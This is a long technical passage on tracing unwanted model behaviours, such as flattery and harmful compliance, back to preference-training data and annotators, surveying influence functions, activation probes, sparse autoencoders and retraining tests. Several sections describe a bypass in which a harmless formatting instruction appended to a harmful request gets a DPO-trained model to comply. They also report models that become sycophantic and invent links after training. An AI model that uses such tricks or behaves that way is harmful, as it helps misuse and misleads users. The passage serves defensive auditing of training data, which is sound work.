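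LESS ignores the length of gradients, which is a drawback when attributing behaviour to annotators. A label's gradient is scaled by 0.05 if the reward model already gives the annotator's choice a probability of 95%, and by 0.5 if it gives the choice 50%. LESS scores don't reflect this difference, so an annotator's total shows how closely their labels resemble the behaviour, much as activation-based methods do, but doesn't predict the effect of removing that annotator. LESS also leaves out the Hessian, so a label's score is no lower when thousands of other labels train the model to do the same thing.

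In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) compared influence functions with gradient similarity on human preferences between short summaries. To save computing power, they kept about 8,500 pairs, dropped the original posts, and trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They used conjugate gradient, an iterative method, to estimate the training pairs' influence on 100 validation pairs. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked training pairs and retrained the model.

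Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity was about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. The reward model did no better than chance without the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, and its accuracy was about 56% without the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful.

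Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suspect that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves steeply, so gradient similarity, which doesn't use the Hessian, can't distinguish a surprising error from ordinary noise. But they also report that gradient similarity and influence functions largely agreed on which pairs were worst, which is hard to reconcile with such different results from removing them. If the pattern holds beyond this small dataset, the best validation set would depend on the method. Labels that cause flattery count as "helpful" when flattery wins in the validation set and "harmful" when plain responses win, so gradient similarity would work better with examples of the unwanted behaviour, and influence functions with examples of the desired one.

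### Influence in each training stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (ICLR 2025), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used influence functions to investigate side effects of preference training. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. On average across the models and both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Recognition of unethical actions improved by 31%, and toxicity barely changed.

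SFT accounted for most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness, while the later stage accounted for most of the privacy leaks. To trace the changes to data, the researchers adapted DataInf to each stage by using that stage's own loss. For reinforcement learning, they could calculate influence only on the reward model, because the language model learns from rewards at that stage, not directly from the preference pairs. An error in a predicted reward gap can therefore grow before it reaches the language model. In the flattery example, the predicted gap after removing the biased tenth is 0.015 instead of zero. At β = 0.05, this error raises the predicted share of flattering outputs at the optimum from the correct 50% to 58%.

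The validation examples were the model's answers from before and after the stage under study, so a training example scored high if it pushed the model in the direction it had actually moved. Li and colleagues divided each score by the largest in the dataset and averaged the results, which gave values between about −0.02 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Low averages often arose when a few examples caused most of the change, so they didn't mean that the data had no effect. Dividing by the largest score also lets a single extreme example shrink all the other scores, so the averages are a poor basis for comparing datasets or annotators.

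The researchers also picked out examples they expected to be harmful, and the scores mostly matched their expectations. One example was a pair in which the chosen response explained how to steal an identity and the rejected one asked how the user planned to do it. The researchers did not group the scores by annotator.

With their training procedure, an investigator who counted only the preference loss could underestimate an annotator's influence. The chosen responses also served as the SFT examples, so each judgement could affect the model in both stages. An annotator who preferred responses that agreed with stereotypes would have put those responses into the SFT data, and most of the increase occurred during SFT. The annotator's total therefore needs to include both stages, with both sets of scores measuring the same change in the final model.

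## Matching behaviour to preference data through the model's activations

Calculating a gradient for every preference pair takes a lot of compute. An approach that needs less uses the model's activations, which are vectors of a few thousand numbers that represent each token at each layer. Many traits of a text, such as refusing a request, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. An investigator who finds the direction for an unwanted behaviour can search for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in that direction.

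### Turning a behaviour into a direction

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, developed a method of this kind for DPO. It has four steps:

1. Find a prompt to which the SFT model and the DPO model respond differently. Feed the prompt and the DPO model's response into the SFT model, and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the response.
2. Do the same with the SFT model's own response, and subtract this average from the first. The result is the behaviour vector.
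3. For each preference pair, average the SFT model's activations over the chosen response and over the rejected one, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the pair's vector.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the behaviour vector.

The formula for the last step is

cosine similarity = (behaviour vector · pair's vector) / (length of behaviour vector × length of pair's vector).

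The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score means the annotator's choice encouraged the kind of change that later appeared in the model.

In this simplified example, the activations consist of two numbers, one for compliance with harmful requests and one for response length. After DPO, the model complies more and writes longer responses, so the behaviour vector is (4, 3).

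| How the chosen response differs from the rejected one | Pair's vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| It complies; both are equally long | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| It is longer; both comply equally | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| It refuses and is longer | (−4, 3) | −0.28 |

The second pair has nothing to do with harmful requests, but it ranks high because the behaviour vector mixes two changes, compliance and greater length. Averaging the behaviour vectors of many prompts removes differences that vary from prompt to prompt, but not differences that always accompany the behaviour. The length difference remains because a response that complies is nearly always longer than a refusal.

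### Finding a behaviour that nobody had specified

Researchers can also use these similarities to find changes that nobody thought to test for. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and random preference pairs from the DPO data of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared every prompt's behaviour vector with every pair's vector and put the similarities in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. A clustering algorithm then moved similar rows together and similar columns together. A block of high values means that the model's responses to one group of prompts changed in the direction that one group of pairs rewarded. Someone has to read the prompts and pairs in the block to work out what they have in common.

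One block contained responses in which the DPO model had started to put headings in bold, and another contained wordier replies to greetings. The researchers checked both changes on new samples. The number of bold markers per response rose from about 1.1 in the SFT model to 6.1 in the DPO model, and the average reply to a short greeting grew from about 20 tokens to 34. The same groups appeared when the researchers repeated the clustering with other random samples.

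A third, more worrying block contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model fulfilled, together with preference pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The same requests had strongly negative similarities with another group of pairs, in which the chosen response was the refusal. The DPO data therefore trained the model both to comply and to refuse, and on these requests the training towards compliance had the stronger effect.

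In another test, on Olmo 3, the method flagged role-play prompts that draw out harmful content. On those prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after.

Clustering may still miss a narrower pattern. According to the paper, clustering uncovered the specific behaviour in the study below. But Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, has a web version of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, that doesn't claim clustering alone would have found it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* says the researchers first noticed the behaviour because some prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M had an unusual format. The block mixed prompts in that format with ordinary harmful requests.

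### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The behaviour appears when a harmless formatting instruction follows a harmful request. In one example, the user asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor, and both the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 7B refuse. When the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT model still refuses, but the DPO model complies in 95% of its responses.

Most prompts of this kind have a weaker effect. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M and sampled 100 responses to each. After DPO on the original data, 7.63% of the responses were harmful, compared with almost none from the SFT model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 25% were harmful. GPT-5-mini classified the responses, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

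The DPO data consisted of 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, some models from a pool of 20 language models wrote responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one.

To build the behaviour vector, the researchers had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that drew harmful responses only from the DPO model and only when a formatting instruction was present, then averaged the 150 resulting vectors. They tested the average by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Steering the SFT model this way raised its rate of harmful responses from zero to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and had little effect on requests without one. A version that used the DPO model's activations for the DPO model's responses raised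 the rate to only 19%, so the method runs every text through the SFT model.

In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a harmful or crude request, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. One prompt asked for an insult to someone called Tobi in medieval British style. Xiao and Aranguri call such pairs mislabelled, which is a judgement about what the model ought to do, since GPT-4o may have graded the insult highly because it followed the instructions.

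They compared their ranking with two others. One used LESS, the gradient-similarity method, adapted to the DPO loss. The other ranked pairs by the difference in toxicity between the two responses, as rated by GPT-5-mini. They removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, then repeated DPO from the SFT model. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after this retraining. Training on the original data gave 7.63%.

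| Change to the data | Random pairs | LESS | AI judge | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 |
| Swap 3,000 | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.89 | 6.38 |
| Swap 12,000 | 5.16 | 2.57 | 4.63 | 6.33 |
| Swap 30,000 | 4.96 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 1.66 |

The activation ranking gave the best result for both kinds of change, a 63% reduction from removing 30,000 pairs and a 78% reduction from swapping them. But its advantage depends on changing a lot of data. Both alternatives worked better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, and choosing pairs at random worked better when they swapped 12,000.

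The best removal results are also close together. LESS reached 3.10% by removing 12,000 pairs, and the activation ranking needed 30,000 to reach 2.86%. Removing random pairs gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, with no steady trend, so two training runs can easily differ by more than the 0.24 percentage points between LESS and the activation ranking.

Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced the behaviour, to 4.96%, probably because reversing 8% of the labels weakens everything DPO teaches, including the harmful part. Consistent with this, accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 72.5% to about 68 or 69%, whichever ranking the researchers used. Removing 30,000 pairs did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, though refusals of safe requests rose slightly.

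Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become a noisy guide to pairs unlike the test examples, while activations still capture similarity in meaning. They did not test this explanation.

Ranking all the pairs by activations took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost roughly $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the AI judge cost $500. These figures leave out the search for the 150 prompts, in which two models each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without it, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. LESS used the same prompts, so its figure omits the same expense, but the AI judge did not need them. The activation method is therefore cheapest for an investigator who already has good examples of the behaviour.

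### Removing the models that wrote the responses

The OLMo 2 data records which model wrote each response, though it has no human annotators to compare. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the percentage of each model's chosen responses that appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, the figure would be about 0.8% for every model, but it was 1.87% for InternLM-2.5-20B.

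They then picked the four models with the highest percentages, removed every pair with a response from any of them, and repeated DPO. They did this separately for each ranking, including a variant of their own that scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour vectors instead of by the average vector.

| Ranking used to pick the four models | Harmful responses after removing their pairs |
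|---|---|
| Activations, closest of the 150 vectors | 1.17% |
| Activations, average vector | 2.33% |
| AI judge | 3.03% |
| LESS | 3.28% |

The best result is lower than any from changing individual pairs, and mathematics scores did not fall. There is only limited evidence, however, that the four models caused the unwanted behaviour.

The first problem is that the best result came from removing at least a quarter of the dataset, because the four models whose responses were removed (InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o) wrote 92,622 of the chosen responses. If they also wrote a fifth of the rejected responses, the total would be about 40%. No published run removed the responses of four randomly selected models, so we don't know how much of the reduction came from picking the right ones.

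The AI judge and the average vector also selected entirely different sets of four models as responsible, yet removing either set cut the rate by more than half. Many models may have written harmful responses, or removing almost any four might have helped. The ranking that produced the best set was also worse at selecting individual pairs, since removing its top 30,000 pairs left the rate at 4.52%.

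Even if these models contributed disproportionately, they were response writers, not annotators. GPT-4o was also one of the writers, but it was the only annotator because it graded all the responses. Writers that complied with harmful requests supplied the harmful responses, and GPT-4o's grades made compliance the preferred behaviour. If a developer replaced the four writers but kept the same judge and rubric, the behaviour could return if another writer complied.

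### Counting by annotator

A developer with annotator IDs could make the same tally for annotators by calculating the share of each person's pairs that rank near the top. That share depends heavily on which pairs they were assigned. In this invented example, a pair scores +0.5 if the annotator chose a response that complied with a harmful request over a refusal, and −0.5 if they chose the refusal. All other pairs score about zero.

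| | Annotator S | Annotator T |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pairs with one compliant response and one refusal | 200 | 30 |
| Compliant response chosen | 40 | 24 |
| Share of all their pairs near the top of the ranking | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Average score on the pairs with one refusal | −0.30 | +0.30 |

Annotator S usually preferred refusal and annotator T usually preferred compliance, but S has more pairs near the top of the ranking because S judged far more pairs involving harmful requests. The average score correctly identifies T because it also counts the pairs at the bottom.

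Averaging an annotator's scores works because the annotator controls only the sign of each score, since picking the other response would have reversed the pair's vector. Subtracting peers' average score on the same pairs would give an annotator effect, as with influence scores, and the same corrections for chance would apply.

Unlike a sum of influences, the average can also reveal a bias that all the annotators share. If they all choose flattery 54% of the time, and each pair scores +0.5 when they choose it and −0.5 when they don't, each annotator's average is 0.54 × 0.5 − 0.46 × 0.5 = +0.04. However, this average doesn't predict how the model would change without that annotator.

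The calculation would take almost no compute once the ranking existed. Xiao and Aranguri worked with a single AI annotator, so it remains to be shown whether the calculation can identify a real annotator who caused a behaviour.

### Influence on a concept

Activations and gradients can also work together. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a weakness of influence functions. Investigators often calculate influence on the model's loss on one test response, and the highest-ranked training examples then tend to share its vocabulary instead of the behaviour of interest. Their solution is to measure influence on the model's activation in a chosen direction:

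f = v · a(x),

where v is the direction of a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and a(x) is the activation vector for a test input x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

One test response advised a user to take violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

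The paper also explains what methods based only on activations leave out. If we drop the Hessian from the formula and ignore how the parameters connect the activations of different texts, what remains is the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Replacing that gradient with a difference in activations gives approximately

v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)].

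Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already used this measure, called projection difference, in their work on directions for character traits. Xiao and Aranguri's score is nearly the same, but it uses the rejected response in place of the model's own and divides out the lengths of the vectors. Cosine similarity therefore resembles an influence score that leaves out how the other training examples affect the parameters.

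Omitting that information saves a lot of time. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples with each method. The vector filter in the table is an even simpler measure, v · a(training response).

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times don't include calculating the inverse Hessian.

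For their main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four datasets in which half of the examples were deliberately bad: extreme opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Training on such examples can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had a language model rate how malicious or sycophantic the retrained model was. They report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

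The advantage was smaller on OASST1, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and annotated. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. A model fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest also scored 67 for following instructions, and 0.8 for malice. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small selections and better on selections above 10%.

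Both experiments used SFT examples rather than preference pairs. The OASST1 conversations came from real people, but the test ranked them without tracing the harmful ones to their contributors. The results suggest that an investigator could search first with the fast methods and use gradients only for behaviours that appear far from the subject of the suspected data.

### Describing preference data with sparse autoencoders

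The methods so far need a direction for the behaviour, which someone has to build from examples. A sparse autoencoder instead learns many directions at once. It is a small neural network that represents each vector as a sum of a few of these directions. Because only a few apply to any one text, they often correspond to things a person can recognise, such as emoji use or a refusal. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a direction and writes a short description of that direction. The descriptions are approximate, but they give an investigator features to test instead of a long list of numbers.

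Movva and colleagues use this technique to describe whole preference datasets. They use a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, a numerical summary of the text, so they don't need the activations of the model under investigation. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A regression then estimates how each feature affects the chance that annotators choose a response, after accounting for length.

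The method distinguishes between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair use emojis, the annotators' choices don't show whether they like emojis. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions for starting conversations, but PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and varied in tone and in willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model instructed to express diverse values, so they varied more in content. Apparent differences in taste between the two groups of annotators may therefore reflect only the responses they had to choose from.

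In the seven datasets that the researchers examined, the preferences that annotators expressed differed widely:

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in how often annotators choose it |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
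| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

Developers often combine such datasets. A model trained on the first and third would receive contradictory signals about whether to comply with harmful requests, and the tendency to comply would come mainly from LMArena's users. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. This evidence comes from real human annotators, but it covers a website's voters as a group rather than particular annotators, and their prompts differed from those in Anthropic's data.

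Movva and colleagues learned individual weights for Community Alignment's annotators in order to personalise models. They can limit the personalisation to selected features, so that a model adapts to someone's taste for paragraphs over bullet points but not to their political views. An investigator could estimate each annotator's weight on a suspect feature in the same way, holding the weights on other features at the average.

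The features are incomplete, since predicting annotators' choices from them achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60.4% of the cases where annotators had explained a choice in writing, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. Like the traits that Findeis and colleagues measured, the features only correlate with people's choices, but Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause the choice.

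### Predicting what a model will learn

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from DPO before running it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT, and applied it to Dolci, the public post-training data of Olmo 3. They also grouped features that tend to be active together, since a sparse autoencoder often splits one behaviour into several narrow features.

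Their first analysis sorts the pairs into clusters by topic, using the features in both responses and ignoring which one was chosen. Each pair then gets a score for each feature: +1 if the feature appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. For a cluster k and a feature group m, the researchers average these scores and calculate

Δ = average score inside k − average score outside k.

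Comparing the cluster with the rest of the data is necessary because chosen responses may be longer throughout the data, which makes many features more common in them. The researchers kept only the differences that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data. A second analysis starts from a type of prompt and looks for features that the labels favour more on those prompts than on other prompts.

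The same formula would work with one annotator's pairs instead of the cluster's. It would then measure how that person's preference for each feature differs from everyone else's, though such a difference could also arise because annotators were assigned different pairs. Bhalla and colleagues grouped the pairs only by content.

To test the predictions, the researchers ran DPO and compared the features in the model's responses before and after. The first analysis accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9), and the second for 58%. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the predictions are likely to be less accurate for unfamiliar prompts. The second analysis covers much rarer patterns, which often make up about 0.1% of the data.

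The first analysis found many pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and harmful responses did become easier to elicit from the model after DPO. This agrees with the MATS programme's finding that DPO partly reversed the safety gains of Olmo 3's SFT stage. The second analysis found pairs that rewarded flattering replies to users with speculative ideas about physics, and others that rewarded adding links to responses on sensitive subjects. After DPO, both behaviours became more common, and nearly all the links the model produced were invented.

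### When the features mislead

Bhalla and colleagues' attempts to prevent the model from learning these behaviours show why a match between data and behaviour isn't enough to establish a cause. They tried removing examples or parts of them, penalising the feature in the reward, steering the model during training, and training with a prompt that asked for the unwanted behaviour.

A direction may represent more than the attribute it is named after. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, including tables and emojis, also became rarer. Their probe for one attribute was behaving like a detector for heavily formatted text in general. An investigator who scored annotators with such a probe could blame someone for bold text when that person favoured tables. Features from sparse autoencoders were more specific but removed less of the targeted formatting,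 possibly because the autoencoder had split "bold" into several features and the researchers had missed some.

The preference pairs that reward a behaviour also may not be where the model learned it. The second analysis had identified pairs that rewarded fan fiction on questionable themes. When the researchers removed the examples that matched relevant text patterns, the behaviour still increased somewhat during DPO. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They attribute the increase to other DPO pairs, which rewarded something related and so strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned.

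Sycophancy was similar. The researchers found few clear examples of it in the DPO data outside the physics cluster, but the SFT model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy. Penalising the feature during DPO lowered the score only to roughly the SFT level, and a large penalty reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks. An annotator who chose the flattering physics replies would have a high activation score for sycophancy, even though most of the model's sycophancy was present before it was trained on that annotator's judgements.

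## Confirming the cause by changing the data and retraining

Influence scores and activations only predict which judgements changed a model. To test the prediction, a developer changes the suspected annotators' data, retrains the model and measures the behaviour again. A difference between the new model and the original isn't enough to show that those annotators caused the behaviour, because removing any data, or even retraining on the same data, can alter a model.

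### Four versions of the training data

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs. The suspected annotators judged 1,000 of them, all on advice prompts, and other annotators judged another 1,000 advice pairs and 8,000 pairs on other subjects. The developer trains one model on all the pairs and a separate model on each of three altered versions of the data. The first version leaves out the suspected annotators' pairs, and the second leaves out the other annotators' 1,000 advice pairs instead. The third keeps every pair, but other people relabel the ones the suspected annotators judged.

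The table gives the percentage of labels that favour flattery under two explanations. In the middle column, the suspected annotators choose the flattering response 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. In the right-hand column, all annotators choose it 90% of the time on advice prompts and 50% of the time on other prompts.

| Training data | The suspects' taste is unusual | Advice prompts favour flattery |
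|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 54% | 58% |
| Without the suspects' pairs | 50% | 54% |
| Without a matched random set | 54% | 54% |
| Suspects' pairs relabelled | 50% | 58% |

Removing the suspected annotators' pairs lowers the rate by four points in both columns, so comparing that version with the full data can't distinguish the explanations. Comparing it with the matched removal does distinguish them, because both versions are missing 1,000 advice pairs and differ only in whose pairs were removed.

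The relabelled version has the same prompts, responses and number of pairs as the full data, so any difference between the models trained on them must come from the choices. Relabelling also works when the suspects were the only people who judged a type of prompt, so that no other annotators' pairs are available for matching. The new annotators should not see the original choices. They may be more careful than the original annotators as a whole, so relabelling anyone's pairs would change the model. To check, the developer can have them relabel a matched set of other annotators' pairs and train on that version too.

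In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to SFT data. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on harmless questions and answers made it comply with more harmful requests. When they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself, compliance rose much less. Most of the increase therefore came from the answers, not from the questions or the fine-tuning process itself.

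### How much training runs differ

In December 2023, after users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, OpenAI said that training runs on the same datasets can produce models that are "noticeably different in personality, writing style ..." and other respects. CIO Dive reported the statement, which came from the official ChatGPT account and gave no figures. Runs differ because training shuffles the data, may start newly added parameters at random values and, in reinforcement learning, samples responses from the model. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

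Fraser and colleagues measured how much results vary between training runs by fine-tuning each of two models on each of two datasets five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the run. Part of that range comes from randomness in sampling the answers.

The variation also depends on the behaviour and the training method, so a developer needs to measure it for the ones in question. When Ferrara and colleagues ran DPO three times on MultiPref, the 95% interval was about four tokens either side of 385 for average response length, and five percentage points either side of 62% for the share of responses with Markdown formatting. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made its models' value preferences less sensitive to the seed.

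Suppose the measured rate of flattery varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and removing the suspects' pairs would lower it by two points. With one run per version, chance alone would produce a difference of at least two points about 35% of the time. The number of runs needed is

runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (standard deviation / effect)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect (the power) at 80%, and the 2 accounts for variation in both versions. The result is 7.84 × 2 × (1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, or about nine runs per version and 36 across all four versions. A t-test needs about ten per version because it allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few runs. Detecting an effect of one point would take 36 runs per version.

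Adding test prompts can't replace these runs, because it reduces the sampling error in each model's rate but not the differences that arise in training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the 200 evaluation questions in its own experiments do not count as 200 independent seeds.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends first estimating the standard deviation with a small pilot of perhaps ten seeds. Three runs are too few, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

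Five runs per version can also produce a false alarm. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two reinforcement learning algorithms with five seeds each and got a significant difference (p = 0.031), although the algorithms perform equally well. They also warn that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no difference. If nine runs per version gave identical average rates of flattery, the 95% interval for the effect would still extend about 1.5 points either side of zero.

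### Cheaper tests

A preference-training run on a 0.5-billion-parameter model took Ferrara and colleagues 70 to 150 minutes on one graphics processor. On an 8-billion-parameter model it took seven to nine hours, even with LoRA. Thirty-six runs would take two to four days on the smaller model and 10 to 14 days on the larger one, and commercial models are much bigger.

To save time, one can train only a reward model on each version of the data and measure how much higher it scores flattering responses than plain ones. This can mislead because a preference that appears in the reward may not show up in the language model's responses. MultiPref's annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured longer responses. After DPO, the small model's implied reward predicted unseen labels 6.6 points better on pairs where only one response used Markdown than on other pairs, which suggests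 it had learned the preference. But the share of its own responses with Markdown rose by only 3.5 points, which users would hardly notice and which is within the variation between runs.

The opposite error is possible too. In the MATS experiment with HH-Harmless, the labels favoured the safer responses, but DPO still made the model less safe. A reward model trained on those labels would probably have looked fine.

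The other way to save compute is to test on a small language model, but the data may affect it differently from the full model. DPO on the same MultiPref judgements added 96 tokens to the average response of the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 to that of the 8-billion-parameter model. Before relying on a small model, the developer should check that it acquires the behaviour when trained on all the data. If it doesn't, the test can't show whether removing the suspects' pairs would help. Tests that use less compute are therefore more useful for choosing which suspects to test fully than for ruling any out.

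### When most annotators share the bias

Removing some annotators won't reduce a bias much if nearly all of them share it, and neither will relabelling if the new annotators share it too. Ferrara and colleagues propose BA-DPO, which instead keeps everyone's judgements and discounts the annotators' preference for a feature during training.

The developer names the feature, and BA-DPO adds a bias term to the DPO loss:

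loss = −average of ln sigmoid(reward gap + (b + u_a) × feature difference).

The reward gap is the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, as in ordinary DPO. The feature difference is 1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. As in the mixed-effects model, b is the shared bias and u_a is the annotator effect. A pooled version leaves out u_a, so it needs no annotator IDs. The developer discards the bias terms after training.

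Each pair's weight in the language model's update is one minus the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. In the MultiPref judgements where one response was clearly longer, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time. At the start of ordinary DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the 73% of choices that favour length outweigh the 27% that don't. If b were 0.99, choices of the longer response would have a weight of 0.27 and choices of the shorter one a weight of 0.73. The two groups would then balance (0.73 × 0.27 = 0.27 × 0.73), and training would not push the model towards longer responses overall.

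Training estimates the bias terms (b) and the language model together. Either could absorb a preference that annotators share, since shared bias can't be separated from quality using votes alone. In these experiments b absorbed most of it, which the researchers attribute to b being easier to optimise and having its own, much higher learning rate. Starting b at 0.99 instead of zero made almost no difference to the small MultiPref model. But in a calibration run with LoRA, when the model's learning rate was raised fourfold, BA-DPO removed 72% of a planted bias instead of 93%.

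The researchers planted the biases in Signed-UltraFeedback, the dataset of signed responses that their 60 simulated annotators judged. On average, these annotators favoured first names coded as female and names coded as black. Some pairs consisted of one response under two different names, so that only the name could explain the choice. The starting model used each kind of name about half the time. The table shows the probability that each model then gave to such names when signing a response, with the pooled version of BA-DPO:

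| Model and type of name | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, female | 50% | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| Qwen 0.5B, black | 52% | 99% | 61% | 81% |
| Llama 8B, female | 47% | 97% | 49% | 95% |
| Llama 8B, black | 52% | 99% | 56% | 93% |

The full version, with annotator effects, gave almost the same models. This makes sense because a language model's training data doesn't show who judged each pair, so the model can learn only what the annotators' choices have in common. The preference for names coded as black was harder to remove from Qwen. A third of the annotators had the opposite preference, so their choices partly cancelled the others' and b came out too low.

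DPO on preferences from MultiPref's real annotators lengthened the average response from 289 to 385 tokens on Qwen and from 310 to 378 on Llama. BA-DPO removed 45–51% of the increase. The learned b was between 0.69 and 0.81, so the method treated part of the preference for longer responses as a judgement of quality.

Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, because longer responses are sometimes better. As a check, the researchers compared how well each model's implied reward predicted unseen labels on pairs with and without a clear difference in length. Qwen's predictions were 13 points better on pairs with a clear difference after DPO, but at most two points better after BA-DPO. An existing method that penalises length removed 77 to 89% of the increase in length, but its models then favoured the shorter response when lengths clearly differed. A larger reduction in length can therefore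 mean that the method has replaced a bias towards longer responses with one towards shorter responses.

The study also tested methods that weight annotators unequally. One, which gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst, removed only 4 to 18% of the shift towards the planted names, and its MultiPref responses were slightly longer than DPO's. Another, which moves weight away from the annotators whose choices the model fits worst, left the average MultiPref response at 386 tokens in a single run. These results are what we would expect if most annotators prefer longer responses, but they don't rule out an influential minority, because neither method selected annotators by that preference.

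BA-DPO can serve as another retraining test. If discounting the preference for a feature prevents the behaviour, that preference probably caused it, however many annotators held it. The developer has to name every biased feature, and a program must be able to detect each one in a response. When the researchers named only gender in the signature data, Qwen still gave names coded as black a probability of 99%, and the method removed just 28% of the shift towards female names. BA-DPO also does not remove bias that the starting model already had.

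### When removing the likely examples does nothing

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove behaviours from a model by finding and deleting the examples that taught them. They used SFT data, without preference pairs or annotators, but their study shows how a retraining test can fail even when the suspected data look right.

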